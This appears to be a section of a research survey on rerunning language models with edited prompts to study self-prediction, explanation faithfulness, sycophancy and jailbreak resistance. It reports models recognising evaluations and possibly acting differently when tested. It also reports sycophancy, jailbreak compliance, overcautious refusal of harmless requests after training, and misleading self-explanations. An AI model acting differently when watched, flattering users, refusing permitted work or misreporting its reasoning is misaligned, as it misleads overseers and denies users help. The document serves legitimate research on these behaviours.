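IgnoreRewards has to train a copy of the agent alongside the original, because a Q-learner keeps its experience in a table that changes every turn. In ordinary use, by contrast, a language model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed, and everything it has seen in a conversation is in the prompt, the text it receives before each reply. An experimenter can therefore find out what the model would have done after a different history just by editing the prompt and running the model again.

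Researchers often run language models on altered inputs to study whether the models are honest, can explain themselves and resist manipulation. They mostly did not frame their experiments as extended environments, but some also make a score or training signal depend on what the model does with an input other than the one it is responding to.

### What carries over

A language model fits the formal definition of an agent better than a Q-learner does, because it reads the whole history before each action. With a language model, Reverse History only requires reversing the order of the conversation's turns, whereas with a Q-learner the environment would have to retrain the agent from scratch on every turn.

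The experimenter can also rewrite the model's own earlier replies. If the model would never have written the new replies, the conversation could not have happened with that model. The model may not detect this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which the best models did much worse than people at recognising their own outputs.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the replies before and after an edit may differ even if the edit had no effect. An experimenter who runs the model on their own computer can fix the random numbers, which makes the replies mostly repeatable. Most researchers instead collect many replies to each prompt and compare how often a behaviour occurs, or set the "temperature" to 0 so that the model always picks the most likely next word.

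Some assistants also store notes between conversations. A copy without those notes isn't the same agent, and a copy that can write to them may change what the original does next, as with the learners that shared a file. Tools cause similar problems, because a web search may return different pages the second time and an email sent by a copy actually goes out. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can't check that the model they rerun today is the one they ran last week.

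### Three uses of a rerun

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give the example of a user who asks what 2 + 2 is, offers 5 as answer A and 4 as answer B, and mentions liking answer A. An experimenter can rerun the model without the user's opinion and then do one of three things:

- Compare the two answers. If the model answers A with the opinion and B without it, the opinion changed its answer.
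- Ask the model whether its answer would change without the opinion, and score its prediction against the rerun.
- Train the model to give the same answer with the opinion as it gives without it.

The experimenter learns about the model from the comparison, but the model isn't scored or rewarded. Only the prediction and the training make a score or reward depend on hypothetical behaviour, as an extended environment does.

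### Comparing answers afterwards

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison. In one of their examples, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function's code doesn't use its two inputs as a maximum and a minimum, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The model misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the inputs a and b reduced this to 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

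Another language model finds such cases by reading thousands of responses and picking out unexpected behaviour. It then tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, for a total cost of roughly $1 to $2 per case. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves it by 15 points or less. They leave out edits in between. The wide gap makes sense because a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points with 30 responses.

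They also tested whether a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, could predict the outcome without a rerun. It read the original conversation and estimated the probability that an edit would matter. Its AUROC was 0.81, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen edit that mattered a higher probability than a randomly chosen edit that didn't about 81% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5. Three kinds of tool for reading the target model's internal activations did not improve the predictions.

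Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor run the target model on altered inputs, because that would be almost the same as doing the experiment. The predictor therefore had to extrapolate from what the target model had already done, as an ordinary environment does with its agent.

### Predicting one's own answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical replies. One prompt asks the model to complete a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, the experimenter asks the model what the second character of its completion would be. If the model completes the sentence with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

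This setup resembles the SelfRecognition environment, which rewards an agent for judging statements about its own behaviour. But Binder and colleagues put the question and the prompt it refers to in separate conversations, so the model's prediction can't affect the reply it is predicting. They asked for a property of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the question and just answer the original prompt. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

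Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt it had not seen in this training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The first model could have improved just by learning patterns from the examples, so the researchers trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples alone explained the improvement, the second model should have predicted that behaviour about as well as the first model did.

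| Model whose replies are predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the gap can't come from one model being more capable. More data didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B, its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

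After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical replies. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new replies 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. The predictions had partly followed the change, which would not have happened if the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour.

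Their proposed explanation is self-simulation, in which the model internally works out how it would complete the sentence and then reads off the second character. This would also explain why the models couldn't beat the common-answer baseline when predicting features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, since a model can perhaps work out one word internally before it answers but probably not a whole story.

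Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence their answers, which is closer to the example with the user's opinion. Self-prediction had no advantage here either. Llama 70B was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 70B 76.5% of the time.

### Is the advantage self-knowledge?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections to this experiment. The models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, and the experiment didn't control for how similar the two models were. A model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it.

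That paper instead tested whether models' explicit judgements about language match the probabilities they assign to sentences. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, the paper covered 21 models and attributed the agreement between judgements and probabilities to general similarity between models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a model's judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

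This could also explain the advantage that Binder and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that the models failed to simulate themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. But it finds no evidence in these results that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

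The dispute matters less for extended environments than for introspection. An agent that simulates itself can use any advantage that comes from similarity, since nothing is more similar to the agent than a copy of it. If an agent runs its own policy on another input and acts on the result, it is self-reflective in the sense used by Alexander and colleagues, even if a very similar agent could have made the same prediction. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also accepts that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks.

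Later results suggest that models don't reliably simulate themselves. In the 2026 study *Strangers to Themselves*, for example, models predicted how often they would show various behaviours. When given a record of their own measured behaviour, the models made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.19 with the true rates. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. The useful information was apparently in the records, and the models had no advantage in reading their own.

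Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model predicts the effects of prompt edits on its own behaviour better than a second trained model does. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change a given behaviour. Each model was trained to predict its own behaviour and, in a separate run, the other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. Both models are small, and the behaviours often depend on long replies, where self-simulation seems to fail.

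Other results favour self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models needed much less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. Karvonen and colleagues also say that Li and colleagues found privileged access in experiments with planted hints, where Binder and colleagues found none. The evidence for self-simulation seems strongest for very short replies by models that were trained to predict themselves.

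The second model is a useful control that the 25-environment battery lacked. Comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider that has the same information can at least show when a good prediction requires no special access to oneself.

### Naming the change that would matter

Researchers can also ask a model to name a change that would reverse its answer, rather than to predict the effect of a given change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, a model read a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, then judged whether the house cost more than $1.5 million. The model then had to revise the description so that it would have given the opposite answer. The researchers checked the revision by giving it to the same model in a new conversation.

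There were only 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers could run the model on every one and find the smallest change that would have worked. The other two tasks, about income and heart disease, were also small enough to test exhaustively.

When the instructions didn't ask for a small change, the models usually succeeded, but with changes much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 reversed its answer every time in all three tasks. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Anyone could guess that this would work, so it is weak evidence of where the model switches from one answer to the other.

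When the instructions asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually made changes that were too small to work. In the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, they found a smallest working change in only 14.9% of cases.

Mayne and colleagues checked two other explanations. Random variation seemed to explain few of the failures, because 91.4% of one model's failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. The arithmetic wasn't too hard either, since o3 was always right when it had to pick the closest of four houses. The most likely problem is that the models weren't predicting their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found that it never explicitly tried to. When they told it to predict its own answers step by step, its success rate rose only from 21.4% to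 23.3%.

They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. An extended environment provides this kind of incentive. The training by Binder and colleagues did too, and it improved short predictions, but it did not consistently improve results on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training.

These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The task is also hard because the model must search for a change as well as predict its effect. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used an easier test on 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, once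 with the explanation and once without it.

They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped predict what they would do with other inputs.

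Some explanations were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Random sampling also limits scores on this test, as it does in IgnoreRewards. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, scored 35.6%. A perfect predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%, because the model didn't always give that answer.

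Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. They take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The drop does show that the explanations contained something specific to the model that wrote them, but the replacements came from models that had not been trained on the first model's behaviour. A model with that training might have closed such a small gap, as one did in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues.

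### Training a model to ignore a cue

Irpan and colleagues describe consistency training, which uses the rerun to change the model. They collect the model's replies to "clean" prompts, such as a multiple-choice question without the user's opinion. They then add the opinion to each prompt and train the model to produce its earlier reply. In the notation used for agents, the model learns to respond to x with π₀(x′), where π₀ is the model before training, x is the prompt with the opinion and x′ is the prompt without it.

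To test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested. They also measured accuracy on the same standard questions without suggestions.

| Model | Avoids suggested answer, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
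| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

All five models became less sycophantic, and their accuracy barely changed. Using the model's own replies seems to matter. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

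The same method also made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as a role-play. On one set of jailbreaks, its compliance rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also became too cautious. On one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

Like IgnoreRewards, consistency training removes something from the input, runs a copy on what is left, and treats the copy's action as the right one. Pseudo-visibility is even more similar to IgnoreRewards, because it too trains a character to act as if something visible weren't there.

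In consistency training, the copy stays fixed because Irpan and colleagues collect the replies once, before the model changes. This is the main difference from IgnoreRewards, where the copy changes along with the agent, so an agent that always takes action 0 matches it every time. A language model that answered A to every question would also be perfectly consistent, but consistency training would train it not to do this because its answers would not match the recorded replies.

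Consistency training also gives the model much more help than an agent gets in IgnoreRewards. The agent receives only +1 or −1 and has to discover what its copy would have done. The model sees the desired reply word by word, so it doesn't have to work out its own hypothetical behaviour. It can succeed just by giving less weight to users' opinions, so a lower rate of sycophancy is no evidence of self-reflection.

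Like IgnoreRewards, the method doesn't check whether the copy's action is good. A model that answers plainly worded harmful requests would learn to answer disguised ones too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the jailbreak prompts where the model had refused the plain request.

### When the altered input looks like a test

All these experiments depend on the model treating the altered prompt as an ordinary one. If the model detects a test and behaves differently because of it, the rerun still shows what the model does with that prompt, but not what it would do in a similar situation in ordinary use, which is usually what the experimenter wants to know.

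An edit can introduce this problem by accident. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", although the user hadn't named a channel. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool. When the investigator changed the default to "testchannel_abc123", the behaviour disappeared. The model does seem to have copied the default, but the new name contains the word "test", which could itself have changed the behaviour of a model sensitive to such cues. An ordinary-sounding channel name would have been safer.

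Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks. *EvalDetectBench* also reports that such scores depend partly on which model wrote the transcript and how the question is worded, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

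These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked. A model that can do this may not consider the possibility unprompted, and *EvalDetectBench* doesn't measure that tendency because the methods for doing so are still immature. Counting how often models mention being tested isn't enough, since they may recognise a test without saying so. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

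Another approach is to examine the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use these activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open-weight models examined. This shows that the activations contain information about the difference, but not that the information affects the model's replies. An experimenter could still run such a classifier on the original and edited prompts, and be wary of the comparison if it rates the edited one as much more like a test.

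Using natural inputs should also help. Karvonen and colleagues took most of their starting prompts from real conversations with users, and Mayne and colleagues (2026) chose altered cases from existing datasets. Mayne and colleagues still saw rare signs that a model was treating an input as a test, and they warn that this could distort future results.

Invented scenarios may be unrepresentative even if models don't recognise them as tests. In *Strangers to Themselves*, researchers ran models on newly generated scenarios as a substitute for the real evaluation. The average correlation between the results and the behaviour they were meant to predict was only 0.14, although the correlation was 0.56 for harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

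It is especially hard to tell from a rerun whether a model behaved a certain way because it suspected a test. With the function randomNum, the investigator could rename two inputs and leave everything else alone. But many features of a prompt can together make it look like a test, and removing them all may change the task as well. Karvonen and colleagues cite unspoken awareness of a test as an example of a cause with no clean counterfactual.
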